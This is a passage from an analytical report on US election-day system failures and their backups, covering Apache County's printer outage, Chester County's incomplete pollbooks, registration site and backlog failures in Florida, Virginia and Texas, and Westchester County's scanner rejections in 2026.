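Polls opened at 6 a.m. on November 5, 2024. At 6:27, elections director Rita Vaughan emailed staff, "All printers are not working with poll books." Within hours, voting had become very slow and in some places seemed to stop, according to Votebeat's *An Arizona county was unprepared for Election Day* (2026), an investigation with the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting. Some polling places had two- to three-hour lines. One voter signed an affidavit about waiting three and a half hours, Fifield (2024) reported from the court hearing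 that evening, where lawyers described people standing outside in the cold.

The county blamed the ballot printers, in public and later in court. But printers at many sites rarely break at the same moment, and the wording of Vaughan's email suggests a fault in the link between the printers and the tablets. Arizona's Secretary of State said that day that both had problems, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Navajo Nation sues to extend polling hours on Election Day*. A week later the cause was still unclear, but electionline's *Navajo Nation leaders want answers about Election Day chaos in Apache County* noted that an update to the pollbooks the day before the election may have played a part. A lawyer for the Navajo Nation told the judge that the county could have avoided the trouble by testing the printers. If the update caused the trouble, only a test with the updated tablets on the afternoon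 before the election would have caught it.

### Were there backup ballots?

The county said people could still vote by other means, such as emergency ballots. Vaughan told the Associated Press that sites had stayed open with paper ballots and accessible voting devices, according to *A technical glitch meant long waits in Apache County, Arizona* (2024). In court, the county's lawyer said that the problems were fixed early in the day and that all voters had been able to vote.

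Other accounts contradict the lawyer. Votebeat's *Apache County, Arizona, official who oversaw troubled Election Day is out* (2025) reports that the emergency ballots quickly ran out, and that at some sites the one or two accessible devices became the only way to vote. Cronkite News' *Voters on Navajo Nation encounter problems on Election Day* (2024) reports that at 3 p.m. the precinct in Chinle and others in the county had no emergency or provisional ballots left. In Navajo Times' *Election Day disruptions in Apache County amid printing issues*, the speaker of the Navajo Nation Council said sites had started with only about a hundred provisional ballots. In the same article, Craig Tsosie, the county's chief deputy recorder, acknowledged that many Navajo voters had been forced to leave and come back later.

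The Navajo Nation was suing the county and had reason to stress the shortages, but journalists also reported them, and the judge accepted that sites had lacked pre-printed ballots and machines. The county's claim is true only in the sense that the sites stayed open and some people could vote at any given time.

A rough calculation suggests that the backup fell far short. By the 35% guideline from Cortés and colleagues, an average Apache precinct, with about 1,190 registered voters, would need about 420 emergency ballots. The accessible devices could not have made up the difference. If each voter takes ten minutes, two devices can serve 156 people over the 13 hours that polls are open. That is only slightly more than the average precinct's 140 or so election-day voters in the July primary (Apache County, *Summary Results Report*, 2024), when turnout was far below that of a presidential election.

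Pre-printed ballots would have been much more practical in Apache County than in Los Angeles or Dallas. Apache voters had to go to an assigned polling place unless they used an accessible device, according to the Navajo Nation's *Complaint* (2024). Each site therefore needed only its own precinct's ballots, and stocking every precinct in the county at the 35% level would have taken about 18,300 sheets.

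The shortage of emergency ballots probably pushed many voters onto provisional ones. In a brief to the Arizona Supreme Court, the Navajo Nation (2024) reported that the county still had 3,405 provisional ballots to process on November 9, four days after the election. The July primary had produced 508, or 3.3% of all ballots. Even if every registered voter had voted in November, 3,405 would be 6.5% of ballots, about twice the July rate. Some increase is normal in a general election, when more people go to the wrong precinct or find a problem with their registration. But each time someone voted provisionally only because no other paper ballot was available, the county had to investigate a registration unnecessarily.

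### Two extra hours at nine sites

The Navajo Nation sued on election day for longer hours at every polling place on the reservation. Just before 7 p.m., when the polls were due to close, Judge Michael Latham held a hearing and ordered nine of the 44 precincts to stay open until 9 p.m.

The order came too late for some voters. Arizona Luminaria's *Reports of voting issues on Navajo Nation in Apache County* (2024) cites Patty Ferguson-Bohnee, who directs a legal project that helps Native voters. She said at about 7:40 p.m. that poll workers were still turning people away and saying the ruling did not apply to them. Five people had already left. An extension depends on someone reaching every affected site within minutes, and on the people there believing the message.

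An order extending voting hours also depends on paper, because votes cast because of it have to be provisional. Several sites had run out of provisional ballots by mid-afternoon. A site that had not received more could stay open until 9 p.m. and have none for people who arrived after 7. Extra hours also do little for someone who gave up in the morning and has no way to hear that the polls are still open.

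Vaughan had left the job by January 2025. Bettis reports in *Failure of democracy* that voters at a public hearing in Chinle described trouble with the machines, registration errors, too little help in their own language and poor access for elders. Better printers would not have solved all of these problems.

Apache County appeared to have changed how people vote by 2026, since its *2026 Elections* (2026) page lists early ballots from the July primary by vote center. If voters can now use any site on election day too, they no longer risk going to the wrong precinct, but each site needs every ballot style in the county, or another way to produce them when the printers fail. That would make a shortage like the one in 2024 harder to prevent than it was with assigned polling places. Storms and flooding have also affected the area, and the Arizona Secretary of State has posted emergency information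 about voting sites on its *Navajo Nation* page. If a polling place moves, its spare ballots are useful only if they are moved too.

### A fault that everyone could see and one that nobody could

Apache County's staff knew within half an hour that the printers were down, but the county had too few backup ballots to switch to. Perhaps a few hundred more at each site would have kept the lines short.

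Pre-printed ballots would not have helped Dallas, because nobody there knew they were needed. Poll workers saw the screen freeze, but they took it for a slow tablet and pressed the button again, which caused the error. With no alarm to prompt a switch, the protection had to be part of every check-in. A worker would compare the precinct printed on the ballot with the one on the screen before handing over the ballot. This takes a few seconds per voter and could lengthen the line at a busy site, and tired workers will sometimes skip it.

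Dallas could also have counted the ballots of each style at every site when the polls closed on the first day, without looking at any votes, and compared the totals with that day's check-ins. Early voting still had days to run, so later voters could have received the right ballots, though the check would not have corrected those already cast.

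## Chester County, Florida, Virginia and Texas: failures in voter registration systems

Chester County, Pennsylvania, had an incorrect voter list, whereas the Dallas County tablets had a correct list but mishandled the ballots. On November 4, 2025, the printed pollbooks in all 230 Chester County precincts left out 75,076 voters registered as Independent, Libertarian, "No Affiliation" or "Non-Partisan", according to MyChesCo's *Chester County Sets Investigation Timeline After Election Day Poll Book Error*. The county already checked in voters on paper, the usual remedy for failed tablets, so it had no simpler method to fall back on.

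The county hired a law firm, Fleck Eckert Klein McGarry, to find the cause. The firm's *Report and Recommendations* (2026) traces the error to one ticked box and several missed chances to notice it.

### One ticked box

Pennsylvania counties make their pollbooks from SURE, the state's voter registration database. The books have to show who has applied for a mail ballot, so staff can't start until applications close at 5 p.m. on the Tuesday before the election. The printing company usually needs the files by noon the next day, which leaves staff one evening and one morning to prepare them.

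Two employees made the pollbooks on October 28. One had worked with the voter rolls for about five weeks and had no earlier election experience. The other, who was demonstrating the steps, had made pollbooks only for the May primary. Neither had formal training in SURE. They worked from the state's training guide, on which the second employee had written notes in May.

Pennsylvania's primaries are generally open only to members of the major parties, so ticking "Only voters for the major parties" was correct in May. A handwritten note next to that option warned against selecting it in presidential elections but did not mention municipal elections, such as the one in November 2025. The guide explained on the following page that the option leaves out other parties. SURE accepted the choice without a warning or a summary for staff to confirm.

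The employees did notice that evening that they had chosen a database format instead of PDF. They told a colleague, who phoned the state with Karen Barsoum, the county's director of voter services. A state official undid the format choice, and staff picked PDF without repeating the earlier steps, so the box stayed ticked. Several people who knew the system were now working on the export, but they dealt only with its format. State officials later told the investigators that a review of the data would probably have revealed the missing voters.

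The files were ready the next morning. Staff could have opened them, but no rule required it, and nobody did. The printed books arrived on Friday at about 3 p.m., and staff sealed them for the chief poll workers to collect on Saturday. In earlier years poll workers could look through the books before election day, but the county had recently begun sealing them, as Walker reported in *Mistake by 'inexperienced' staff forced 1000s to cast provisional ballots*. Sealing protects a list from tampering, but here it also kept the people most likely to notice a gap from seeing the books. Shortly before the polls opened, a chief poll worker who was not registered with a major party unsealed a book and could not find their own name.

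Almost any check of the pollbooks would have caught the error. They left out an average of 326 people per precinct, so opening one file and looking for one voter known to be an independent would have been enough. Checking one ballot in Dallas County would probably have missed the problem there, because most of the ballots were right. Pennsylvania law requires a county's registration commission to compare the pollbooks with the database and correct them by noon on the third day before an election. In Chester County the elected commissioners serve as that commission, and the investigators found that they had not formally done this. Allegheny County told Walker that it spot-checks its books.

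### Whose error it was

The Pennsylvania Department of State, which runs SURE, said the county was responsible. A spokesperson told Walker that the default setting includes all voters, that a county employee had overridden it, and that no other county had made this mistake in the 15 general elections since 2010. Pennsylvania has 67 counties, so that is one such failure in roughly 1,000 sets of general election pollbooks.

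The good record suggests that most offices either know about the box or check the result, but it is a weaker defense of the software. Ticking the box is correct for a primary but wrong for a general election, so people who learn the job in a primary learn to tick it. A screen showing how many voters the export contained would have given them a reason to stop. The department has in effect conceded that the design was a problem, since it says the system replacing SURE will not let counties select only major parties for a general election.

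The investigators partly blamed high staff turnover, which they attributed to stressful elections and better pay in nearby counties. At a public meeting in February 2026, former employees and residents blamed Barsoum's management instead, and complained that the firm had not interviewed anyone who had left. Barsoum said in *Chester County will add supervision, new accuracy checks after pollbook error* (Walker, 2026) that the critics had been dismissed or had performed poorly. Whatever caused the turnover, the office gave an essential task to two unsupervised people who had one election's experience between them. The county's own manuals would not have helped them, because neither covered pollbooks.

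Chester County's *Action Plan in Response to the Poll Book Error of November 2025* (2026) accepts most of the firm's recommendations, including two signatures on each pollbook export, spot checks, and contingency plans for getting provisional ballots and supplemental books to precincts quickly. All were still marked open in January 2026.

### Nine hours to correct the books

The county learned of the problem at 6:48 a.m. Barsoum first suggested that voters missing from the books sign by hand, near where their names should have been, and vote as normal. The state advised against it. Somebody registered in another county could have voted that way, and officials cannot remove a ballot from the count once a machine has read it. The county feared such votes could invalidate the whole election. By 7:40 it had decided that voters missing from the books would use provisional ballots until corrected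 books arrived.

State officials expected to produce the supplemental books in about an hour. They had made such books before, but only for small numbers of voters, and SURE could not do it for about 76,000. The software company rewrote part of the roughly 20-year-old system's code while people were voting. The state then generated a list of all voters, removed the Democrats and Republicans, and had a second analyst repeat the work independently. The files reached the county at about 12:30 p.m. Employees and volunteers printed and bound 230 books, and park police and emergency services staff helped deliver them. The last books were on their way by 3:45 p.m., nearly nine hours after the first call.

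By then, these voters had been casting provisional ballots for more than half of the day. The county printed extra materials and got more from Delaware and Philadelphia counties in case precincts ran out. Late in the afternoon it asked a court for one extra hour of voting, and the judge granted two. Anyone who joined the line after 8 p.m. had to vote provisionally, including Democrats and Republicans whose names had been in the books.

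Voters cast about 12,600 provisional ballots, or 6.4% of the county's vote, more than in any other recent election there. Some of these ballots had nothing to do with the missing names. The county had accepted 11,197 provisional ballots by November 13, and the elections board accepted another 1,400 four days later, according to WHYY's *An investigation is underway into Chester County's poll book snafu*. The law firm puts the number counted slightly lower, at 12,335, or about 98% of those cast.

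Officials said few people had left without voting, according to Butler Eagle's *2 Pennsylvania counties had to replace poll books*, but nobody kept a count. Even if every provisional ballot had come from a missing voter, those ballots would account for only 17% of the 75,076 missing voters. The others voted by mail, used a supplemental book later in the day, or did not vote.

### A backup made from the same data

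If Chester County had used e-pollbooks and kept printed lists in reserve, with both made from the October 28 export, both would have left out the same people, which is a common-cause failure. Poll workers might even have trusted the mistake more because the two lists agreed. The table shows how several possible backups would have performed.

| Possible backup | Where its names come from | Would it have helped the missing voters? |
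|---|---|---|
| Second printed copy of the pollbook | The same files | No |
| E-pollbook loaded from the same export | The same files | No |
| Book printed from a separate export, made by someone else | The database | Yes, if that person left the box empty |
| Phone call to the county office to look up a voter | The database | Yes, one voter at a time |
| Provisional ballot | None until officials check eligibility later | Yes |

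On the same day, Fayette County, in southwestern Pennsylvania, had a backup of the third sort. The Department of State had mistakenly supplied the county's e-pollbooks with data from the 2024 voter file, and some people found themselves listed as having already voted. The county had separately made paper books with accurate data, so election workers were told to switch to those. The state called the mistake "human error", according to the Butler Eagle. The paper books helped because their data did not come from the faulty file. It also helped that the error was easy to recognize, since people know whether they have already voted.

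The phone call is harder to scale up. Two-minute calls for 12,600 voters over 13 hours would have kept about 32 people on the phone without a break, with more needed at busy times. Los Angeles County's help desks could not answer all their calls in 2020. A smaller phone line could still have helped the precincts with the fewest provisional ballots.

Voters could cast provisional ballots without a correct list on election day. Over the following two weeks, county staff used the complete database to determine who was registered, which took about 12,600 individual reviews. This method works only if a correct record exists by the time someone looks for it. Chester County had one throughout, because the error was only in the export from the database.

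### Florida and Virginia, 2020: websites that failed at the deadline

A provisional ballot cannot help people who were unable to register, because officials will have no registration record to find later. Two states faced this problem in October 2020, when their online registration sites failed on the last day to register for the presidential election.

Florida's voter registration deadline was midnight on October 5. The registration site became unreliable in the final hours, and Secretary of State Laurel Lee said it had received as many as 1.1 million requests an hour. Deadlines always produce a rush like this, so the site failed when people had the least time to try again. Governor Ron DeSantis reopened registration until 7 p.m. the next day, and about 50,000 people registered in the extra time.

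Voting rights groups sued for a longer extension, arguing that many people had not heard about the short one in time. Federal judge Mark Walker refused on October 9. He estimated from past registration trends that more than 20,000 additional people might have registered if the site had worked, and called the decision "an incredibly close call". But he concluded that reopening registration again would burden election offices already preparing for the vote, and that preventing this disorder mattered more.

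Virginia's registration site went offline on October 13 because workers on a roadside utility project in Chesterfield County cut a fiber-optic cable, not because of high demand. The cut kept the site down until mid-afternoon and also disconnected local registrars from the state system. Governor Ralph Northam supported extending the registration deadline but said he had no power to do it. Civil rights groups sued, and the next day a federal judge, John Gibney, extended the deadline to the end of October 15. The state did not oppose the request, so the case was much easier than Florida's.

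Both states also accepted paper applications, which clerks could take during the outage and type in later. Virginians who found the site down in the morning and knew about the paper option could go to a registrar's office or mail a form that day. Florida's site failed in the evening, when most offices had closed and it was too late for most people to get a postmark, so many Floridians missed the chance to use paper by a few hours.

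Extending the deadline worked better for people who had waited until the evening, but each state had to decide under pressure who had the authority to extend it and how much extra time was fair. A rule written in advance could settle both points. It might, for example, restore the hours lost and add a full day for people to hear about the extension. Election offices can manage this in early October because they still have weeks to process applications. They are much less able to do so when applications arrive late for another reason, as Texas counties discovered six years later.

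### Texas, 2026: half a million applications that never arrived

Texans can register to vote online only while renewing or updating a driver's license on the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS) website. The department handled about 2 million voter registrations a year, according to The Texas Tribune's *As Texas refuses online voter registration, paper applications get lost* (2024).

After one of the department's software suppliers made an update in October 2025, some applications stopped reaching the counties. In March 2026 a state lawmaker raised a problem with registration records, and the agencies said they had resolved it, but complaints continued. In August the agencies realized how large the problem was, and in late September, before the October 5 registration deadline, they sent at least 500,000 records to county offices, according to Contreras (2026), in *Texas voter registration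 delays flagged months before notice*.

Estimates of the backlog differ. Hutzler (2026), in *Texas' backlog of voter registrations needs immediate fix*, puts it at nearly 600,000. Draeger-Mazer (2026) reported in *Texas voter registrations hit record 19 million* that the state had a record 19 million registered voters that month. The backlog therefore equaled about 3% of the rolls, though some of the records were updates from people who were already registered.

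The failure went unnoticed for most of a year because applicants had no obvious reason to think anything was wrong, and counties could not tell that any particular application was missing. The total number of records could have revealed the problem. If 500,000 records went missing over 11 months, and the department normally sent about 1.8 million in that time, counties were getting roughly a quarter fewer than usual. A monthly comparison of registration requests on the DPS site with records received by the counties would have shown the gap much sooner. Experts who spoke to Contreras said the agencies should have tested how their systems worked together after each update.

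The state agencies had another chance to find the fault in July, when voting rights groups wrote to ask whether they were complying with a 2021 legal settlement over registration through DPS. Both agencies said they were, according to the groups' lawsuit. DPS says it fixed the fault on September 13. The groups sued in October for a permanent order, and Hutzler reports that they argued the court should not rely on the state's word that the fault was fixed.

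### Clearing the backlog through TEAM

County staff then had to process the records by hand, checking that each person was not already registered elsewhere and that the street address was right, so that the voter would get the correct ballot. Harris County, which includes Houston, had more than 75,000 records. Bell County received more than 12,000, according to KXXV's *Bell County elections office works to clear massive voter registration backlog* (2026). Randall County received 3,388 for an office of five people, nearly 700 each. Its election administrator, Shannon Lackey, worked into the evening at her desk and took work home, without expecting overtime pay.

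All of this manual work had to go through TEAM, the state's registration and election management system. *Texas voter registration system slows response to backlog* (Contreras, 2026) quotes Lackey as saying, "I can't work right now." She said the system kept displaying "an error occurred" and then did nothing.

County officials had complained about TEAM since an upgrade in July 2025. In a September survey by their association, many users said core functions, especially voter registration, were difficult to use or not working, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. Respondents praised TEAM's support staff. Only about 114 of more than 600 members answered, and people with problems may have been more likely to reply. In October, groups representing election officials asked the state to halt the rollout, according to Votebeat.

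Bexar County, which includes San Antonio, had already been through a smaller version of the 2026 crisis. In autumn 2025 its backlog grew to more than 70,000 registrations, and the county hired dozens of temporary workers to clear it in shifts before the November election. The San Antonio Current reported that some voters' registrations were still missing when they came to vote, including that of a county commissioner, Tommy Calvert. Calvert later said that TEAM had cut the rate of work from 24 voters an hour to eight. If that is the rate for one worker, Randall County's backlog would take about 140 hours of work at the faster speed and more than 420 at the slower one. Extra staff help, but at the slower speed three workers are needed to do what one did before.

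In May 2026 a spokesperson for the Secretary of State's office defended the system, saying that Texas had held five successful elections with the new TEAM, according to Texas Public Radio's *Secretary of State Nelson and Bexar County leaders spar over timeline* (2026). The elections did take place, but in Bexar County their success depended partly on temporary workers. In June, state senator Paul Bettencourt, a Republican, said at a hearing that the fixes had to be made before November for Texas to claim integrity in its voter roll, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

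Paper applications would not have let the counties bypass TEAM either. Staff have to type them into the same kind of system, and they can go missing on the way to the office. A paper form would have helped individual voters who knew their online application had failed and still had time before October 5. The counties received the state's records less than two weeks before that date.

### What was finished before voting began

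On October 15, four days before early voting, the state announced that the backlog was clear, according to Wilder (2026), in *Massive Texas backlog of voter registrations that scrambled workers has been cleared*. Harris County had finished earlier in the month. However, WGAU's summary of the same story (2026), under the same title, refers to "most Texas counties". Still, county offices had worked through hundreds of thousands of records in about three weeks, using software that many of them considered broken. They had just enough time because the fault came to light in August rather than October.

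The same day, counties learned that another state error had held up thousands of address changes voters had submitted on a state website since September 1. Staff had to identify the changes that had come in before the October 5 deadline and update those records before early voting began on Monday, Contreras (2026) reported in *A new backlog of thousands of voter registration records emerges in Texas*. Not every county was affected, and the state did not immediately give a total.

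This smaller backlog may have been harder to correct at the polls. A person whose name is missing from the list can ask for a provisional ballot, and county staff can then look for the application. But a person who has moved within the county is still listed at the old address, so the check-in tablet selects a ballot for the old district, and nothing prompts the poll worker to offer a provisional one. Unless the voter notices the address on the screen, they cast the wrong ballot, as happened in Dallas County.

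## Westchester County, 2026: scanners that could not read the ballots

On November 3, 2026, voters in Westchester County, New York, could check in and mark their ballots as usual, but the scanners rejected the ballots in all but one of the county's municipalities. Westchester lies just north of New York City, and its northern part belongs to the 17th Congressional District, where Republican Mike Lawler was defending a House seat against Democrat Cait Conley. The race was one of the most expensive in the country and could have helped decide which party controlled the House.

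### Eight hours without an explanation

The scanners began rejecting ballots shortly after the polls opened at 6 a.m., according to *'How the left steals elections'* (Rivas, 2026), an article for Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer. By 8:14 a.m., polling places were collecting ballots in secure bags to count later (Katz, 2026, *Problems reported with voting machines in Westchester*).

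At 10:15 a.m. the county's elections board acknowledged a countywide problem but gave no details, according to WAMC's *Westchester County working to address voting machine issues* (2026). Early in the afternoon, O'Bier (2026), in *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County*, attributed the problem to the barcode on the ballots. At 2:21 p.m. state Attorney General James (2026) posted that the Board of Elections had identified the cause and was working to restore the scanners at every polling place.

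That evening, *Voting machine snafu may delay results in NY House race* (Yi and Campbell, 2026) reported the state board's explanation. Some scanners lacked a programming update they needed to recognize the ballots. Staff had updated the ballot-reading software in only one municipality in the county.

Officials announced that they knew the cause more than eight hours after the scanners rejected the first ballots. Poll workers did not need to know the cause to switch to the bags, because a rejected ballot was enough reason to do so.

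### How a scanner recognizes a ballot

A scanner identifies a vote by the position of the marked oval, not by reading the candidate's name. Before each election, staff prepare election files and load them onto the scanners. The files list every ballot style, the contests on it, and the exact position of the oval next to each candidate.

Polling-place scanners vary by manufacturer but work in broadly the same way. The scanner takes an image of the ballot and finds the black marks printed along its edges, which show how the sheet is lined up. It then reads a barcode or a pattern of marks that identifies the ballot style and looks up that style in its files. Only then can it measure how dark each oval is and add a vote for the candidate listed at that position. If an earlier step fails, the scanner returns the ballot.

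Different faults can look the same to a voter. In Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2022, tabulators at about 60 vote centers could not read ballots because the printing was too light, according to Axios' *Equipment failure caused Maricopa ballot problems, report concludes* (2023). A report for the county's supervisors attributed the light printing to longer ballots and a change in paper weight. In York County, Pennsylvania, in 2019, scanners rejected ballots printed on the wrong size of paper, and staff counted them by hand.

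Westchester also had a smaller failure in 2018, when the county delivered machines that were not programmed for the district that received them, The Washington Times (2018) reported. The correct machines arrived by 8:30 a.m. Until then, officials made voters use affidavit ballots, New York's name for provisional ballots, although nobody doubted these voters' eligibility. In 2026 the county used emergency ballots instead.

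A scanner fails most safely when it returns a ballot it does not recognize. If the scanner's files had listed the same code with the candidates in different positions, it could have accepted the ballots and credited votes to the wrong people, and nobody would have known to use the bags. In 2019 and 2023, machines in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, gave voters or officials wrong information.

### What is known about the cause

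Two days after the election, News 12's *Vote counting continues in Westchester after widespread machine problems* (2026) noted that some accounts blamed the machines' programming and others blamed the pre-printed ballots. On November 10, the station was still describing the problem as an issue with the paper ballots.

The two accounts may describe the same fault. A scanner recognizes a ballot only if the ballot's code matches an entry in the scanner's files, so a mismatch can be blamed on either the ballot or the files. If only updated scanners could recognize the code, the barcode and the missing update would both have caused the rejections. The state board's account is stronger because it explains why one municipality was unaffected. A countywide misprint would not obviously spare a single town or city, although that municipality's ballots could have differed in some other way.

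The state's explanation leaves several questions open. "Ballot-reading software" could mean the program that runs the scanner or the election files that staff load for each contest. Changing the program would be a much bigger step, since states certify specific versions of voting systems. It is also unclear why the scanners needed an update, when staff updated those in the one municipality, and whether someone overlooked the others or an attempt to update them failed. The county elections office, the state board and any outside supplier may each have been responsible for part of the work.

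Ken Jenkins, the county executive, promised a bipartisan review and confirmed on November 10 that it would go ahead (Katz, 2026, *Jenkins plans to move ahead with panel*). By the end of the month the results were certified and county officials were still preparing the review (News 12, 2026, *Democrats sweep Westchester County legislature after election results certified*). Until the panel publishes its findings, the explanation for the failure rests on the state board's short statement. The board may well be right, but it gave that explanation on the day of the failure, and in 2020 Los Angeles County first blamed network problems that it later ruled out as the main cause.

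### The test that should have caught it

Election offices normally run a logic and accuracy test before they send out equipment. Staff mark a set of ballots with a known number of votes for each candidate, scan them, and compare the scanner's totals with those numbers. The test can reveal a file that assigns votes to the wrong candidate. It also reveals a scanner that will not accept the ballots at all, which is much easier to notice.

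In Westchester, even a tiny version of this test should have caught the problem. Scanners failed in every municipality but one, so staff would have found a faulty scanner by running one real ballot through one machine from each of two municipalities, without checking the totals.

Three conditions have to hold for such a test to mean much:

- The ballots come from the same print run that voters will use. A test deck printed separately, or an image loaded into the machine, may carry a code that the real ballots do not.
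- The scanner is one that will go to a polling place, in the state in which it will go there.
- Nobody changes the files, the software or the ballots afterward.

Any of these could have failed in Westchester. For instance, the county may have tested every scanner successfully and then changed the ballots, or it may have tested only machines that already had the update. The panel could settle much of this by checking whether each scanner was last tested before or after the final change to the ballots and files.

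The third condition is difficult to meet because late changes are common. A court may remove a candidate, or someone may find a misspelled name after the tests are finished. Retesting hundreds of machines takes days that an office may not have. An office could instead repeat a short test on a few machines from different places after every change, however minor it seems. Apache County had a similar gap in 2024, when an update to its pollbooks the day before the election may have cut off its printers.

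Poll workers can't easily make up for a missed test on election morning. The scanner's totals have to start at zero, and running a sample ballot through a live machine would add votes to the count. The test has to happen before staff clear and seal the scanners, and someone at the county office has to keep a record of it.

### Why spare scanners would not have helped

A faulty scanner is usually a local problem. Spotlight PA (2025) examined malfunction reports from three Pennsylvania elections and found that the malfunctions had delayed or prevented voting for 1,673 people, equal to 0.014% of the votes cast. Officials most often replaced the equipment, while others reset the machine or sent voters to a second one. The quickest repairs typically involved a trained county worker visiting the polling place.

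Westchester's failure affected at least 47 times as many ballots in a single day. Those remedies would have done little against this common-cause failure, because a replacement scanner from the same warehouse would probably have lacked the same update.

Resetting a scanner would not have supplied the missing files either. Westchester County's undated poll worker booklet for the ImageCast scanner, which may not be the model that failed in 2026, includes a page on receipt tape errors. Poll workers can fix that kind of fault with a booklet. Updating the software is a job for county staff, who on election day would have had to visit polling places across the county and change machines already in use. The number of bagged ballots suggests that at many sites the repair came late or not at all.

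### Ballots in orange bags

As a fallback, poll workers put ballots that the scanners rejected in the county's designated orange emergency bags. The voters then went home, and staff kept the bags secure until they could count the ballots. News 12's *Westchester County scans 79,447 emergency ballots as counting continues* (2026) reported the board's assurance that nobody had been turned away or told to come back later.

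Westchester's voters mark paper ballots with a pen on every election day, so the polling places already had one for each person they expected and did not need a separate emergency stock. The only difference between an emergency ballot and an ordinary one was that the emergency ballot went into a bag. Apache County, which printed ballots at check-in, had too few in reserve in 2024. The usual advice to hold enough emergency ballots for two or three hours matters much less where voters already have paper ballots before they reach the machine that fails.

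Switching quickly also kept the lines down. In Maricopa County, election workers caused long waits by repeatedly trying to feed rejected ballots into the tabulators, according to Axios. Every extra attempt lengthens the line, as slow check-in did in Los Angeles. PolitiFact reported that in Cambria County, Pennsylvania, in 2024, scanning errors led to long lines and many people left without voting, according to the county's own petition for longer hours. Some Westchester voters may also have given up, since the board's assurance was only about voters being turned away by staff. But Lawler and Conley both urged voters to stay, and Rivas reported that voting continued without interruption.

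Voters did lose the chance to correct a ballot on which they had marked too many candidates in a contest. A scanner at a polling place can return such a ballot, and the voter can ask for a new one. When staff scan it days later, the voter has gone and the vote in that contest is lost. If one ballot in a thousand had this mistake, about 80 of the first 79,447 emergency ballots would be affected. A sign at each bag telling voters to check their ballots would have been a cheap partial substitute for the scanner's check.

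### A week of scanning

With the bags filling up, officials had to decide how to count the ballots. On election evening, both campaigns were seeking a joint court order to set a protocol, and Jenkins said they wanted to be sure they could properly oversee the counting. It was unclear whether the count would begin that night. A protocol matters more for bagged ballots than for ballots scanned in front of the voter, because bagged ballots pass through several people's hands before they are counted. A good protocol settles who may open a bag, which observers must be present, and how staff record the number of ballots inside. Settling these points before the election would have saved several hours that night.

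In *Westchester ballot counting takes place in Arsdley*, Katz (2026) reported that counting began at 11 a.m. the next day in Ardsley. Police guarded the ballots, and candidates came to watch. Bipartisan teams scanned 15,467 ballots that Wednesday, after the late start, and about four times as many on Thursday (63,980), for a total of 79,447. At Wednesday's rate, those ballots alone would have taken more than five days.

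Staff counted the ballots by machine. A scanner with the right files can read a ballot as well three days later as on election day, so the manual part of the fallback was collecting, sealing, moving and guarding the paper. Reading every contest on every ballot by eye would have been a far larger job, as Nye County, Nevada, and Gillespie County, Texas, learned when they tried to count all their ballots by hand. Westchester might have had to count by hand too if nobody had been able to correct the files.

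The fallback let poll workers collect votes without the scanners, but counting those votes still depended on someone repairing the same kind of system that had failed. This was acceptable because a count can wait several days, while voters at a polling place usually can't.

The count also took longer to finish than the results page might have suggested. By the morning of November 7 the board was reporting results from all of the county's election districts (Katz, 2026, *Westchester election results reported*), but it did not announce until November 10 that it had scanned every emergency ballot (News 12, 2026, *Board of Elections*). A district appears as reported once it has sent in some results, even if some of its ballots are still unscanned.

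Even then, officials could still check the figures. If they compare voter check-ins with ballots, as Texas counties do, a bag forgotten in a closet would show up as a gap between the two at one site. New York counties also audit their scanners after an election. For the June 2026 primary, the Westchester County Board of Elections' *2026 Primary Election Candidate Notice w Early Canvass Law* (2026) scheduled one audit of election day and early voting and another of scanners that had counted absentee ballots. Audits are particularly useful after a failure like this one, because the scanners in Ardsley were using files that staff had just corrected.

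### Fraud claims before the count had started

Accusations began while people were still voting, and Rivas collected several. Claudia Tenney, a Republican member of Congress from New York, wrote that the state's Democrats would do anything to cheat. The activist Scott Presler said officials were trying to steal the election, and the commentator Katie Miller claimed that voters were being turned away. None of them had evidence, and the theory made little sense. The county's elections board is bipartisan, and Westchester is heavily Democratic, so keeping its residents from voting would have helped Lawler.

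A delay like this can still produce a suspicious-looking pattern. The northern Westchester part of the district had favored the Democratic presidential candidate by more than 25 points in 2024, while Lawler's base was in Rockland County, where the scanners were not at issue. If 40,000 of the bagged ballots came from the district and favored Conley by 25 points, counting them would move the margin 10,000 votes toward Conley, a day or more after the other results appeared. The real shift would probably have been smaller, because election-day voters tend to be more Republican than early and mail voters. But a leading candidate could easily fall behind through ordinary counting, and people who had already heard claims of cheating would likely take this as proof.

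New York had a milder version in 2022, when a printing fault in Washington County sent ballots to an emergency box. The campaign of Elise Stefanik, a Republican member of Congress, acknowledged the printing problem but said it was exploring all its legal options, WRVO (2022) reported. The campaign's press release also advertised an "election integrity" hotline that appeared to have no connection to the state board. Rogers, a Republican election commissioner in the county, answered that every ballot would count, whether it went into the machine or the box. The Cambria County fault in 2024 prompted similar claims of a stolen election, though that county had voted for Donald Trump by 37 points in 2020. Such claims seem to follow any visible failure, regardless of which party it might hurt.

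Mike Lawler had the most reason of any candidate to object in Westchester, but he did not. On election day he told voters, "Every ballot will be counted." He also said that the public needed an answer that night, and he had conceded by 11:03 p.m., according to Scalia's *Mike Lawler concedes race to Cait Conley in NY-17* (2026). Thousands of ballots were still in bags when he told supporters that once Westchester finished counting it would be "pretty clear that we will be short", Raw Story's *'We will be short'* (2026) reported.

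The concession probably did more than any official statement to calm the dispute, but the county could not have planned for it. The concession had no legal effect on the count, and a losing candidate in a closer race would have had good reason to wait before conceding. A fallback that takes a week will sometimes be needed in a race decided by a few hundred votes, and then the bags, the seals and the record of who handled them would become evidence in court.

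Local candidates waited longer for results. On November 5, James Nolan, a county legislator, said that more than 12,000 votes remained uncounted in his race alone. Three days later, Democrat Michael Peppard led Republican incumbent Margaret Cunzio by about 2,000 votes in another county district, while counting continued and several other races narrowed, according to News 12's *Updated vote counts narrow several Westchester races as ballot counting continues* (2026). Democrats swept the county legislature in the certified results.

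## Northampton County, 2019 and 2023: the dispute over what counts as a paper backup

Westchester's voters marked their ballots with a pen, so the paper in the orange bags showed their choices regardless of what the scanners did. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, voters make their choices on a machine, which marks the paper for them. The county spent about $2.8 million on some 320 of these machines, the ExpressVote XL from ES&S, and first used them in the general election of November 5, 2019. ES&S also made the check-in software that Texas later decertified.

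The voter inserts a blank card, makes choices on a large touchscreen and presses print. The machine prints those choices on the card as a barcode and as text, then shows the card behind a window. The voter can cast the card or start again with a new one. The machine counts the vote from the barcode and keeps the card in an internal box.

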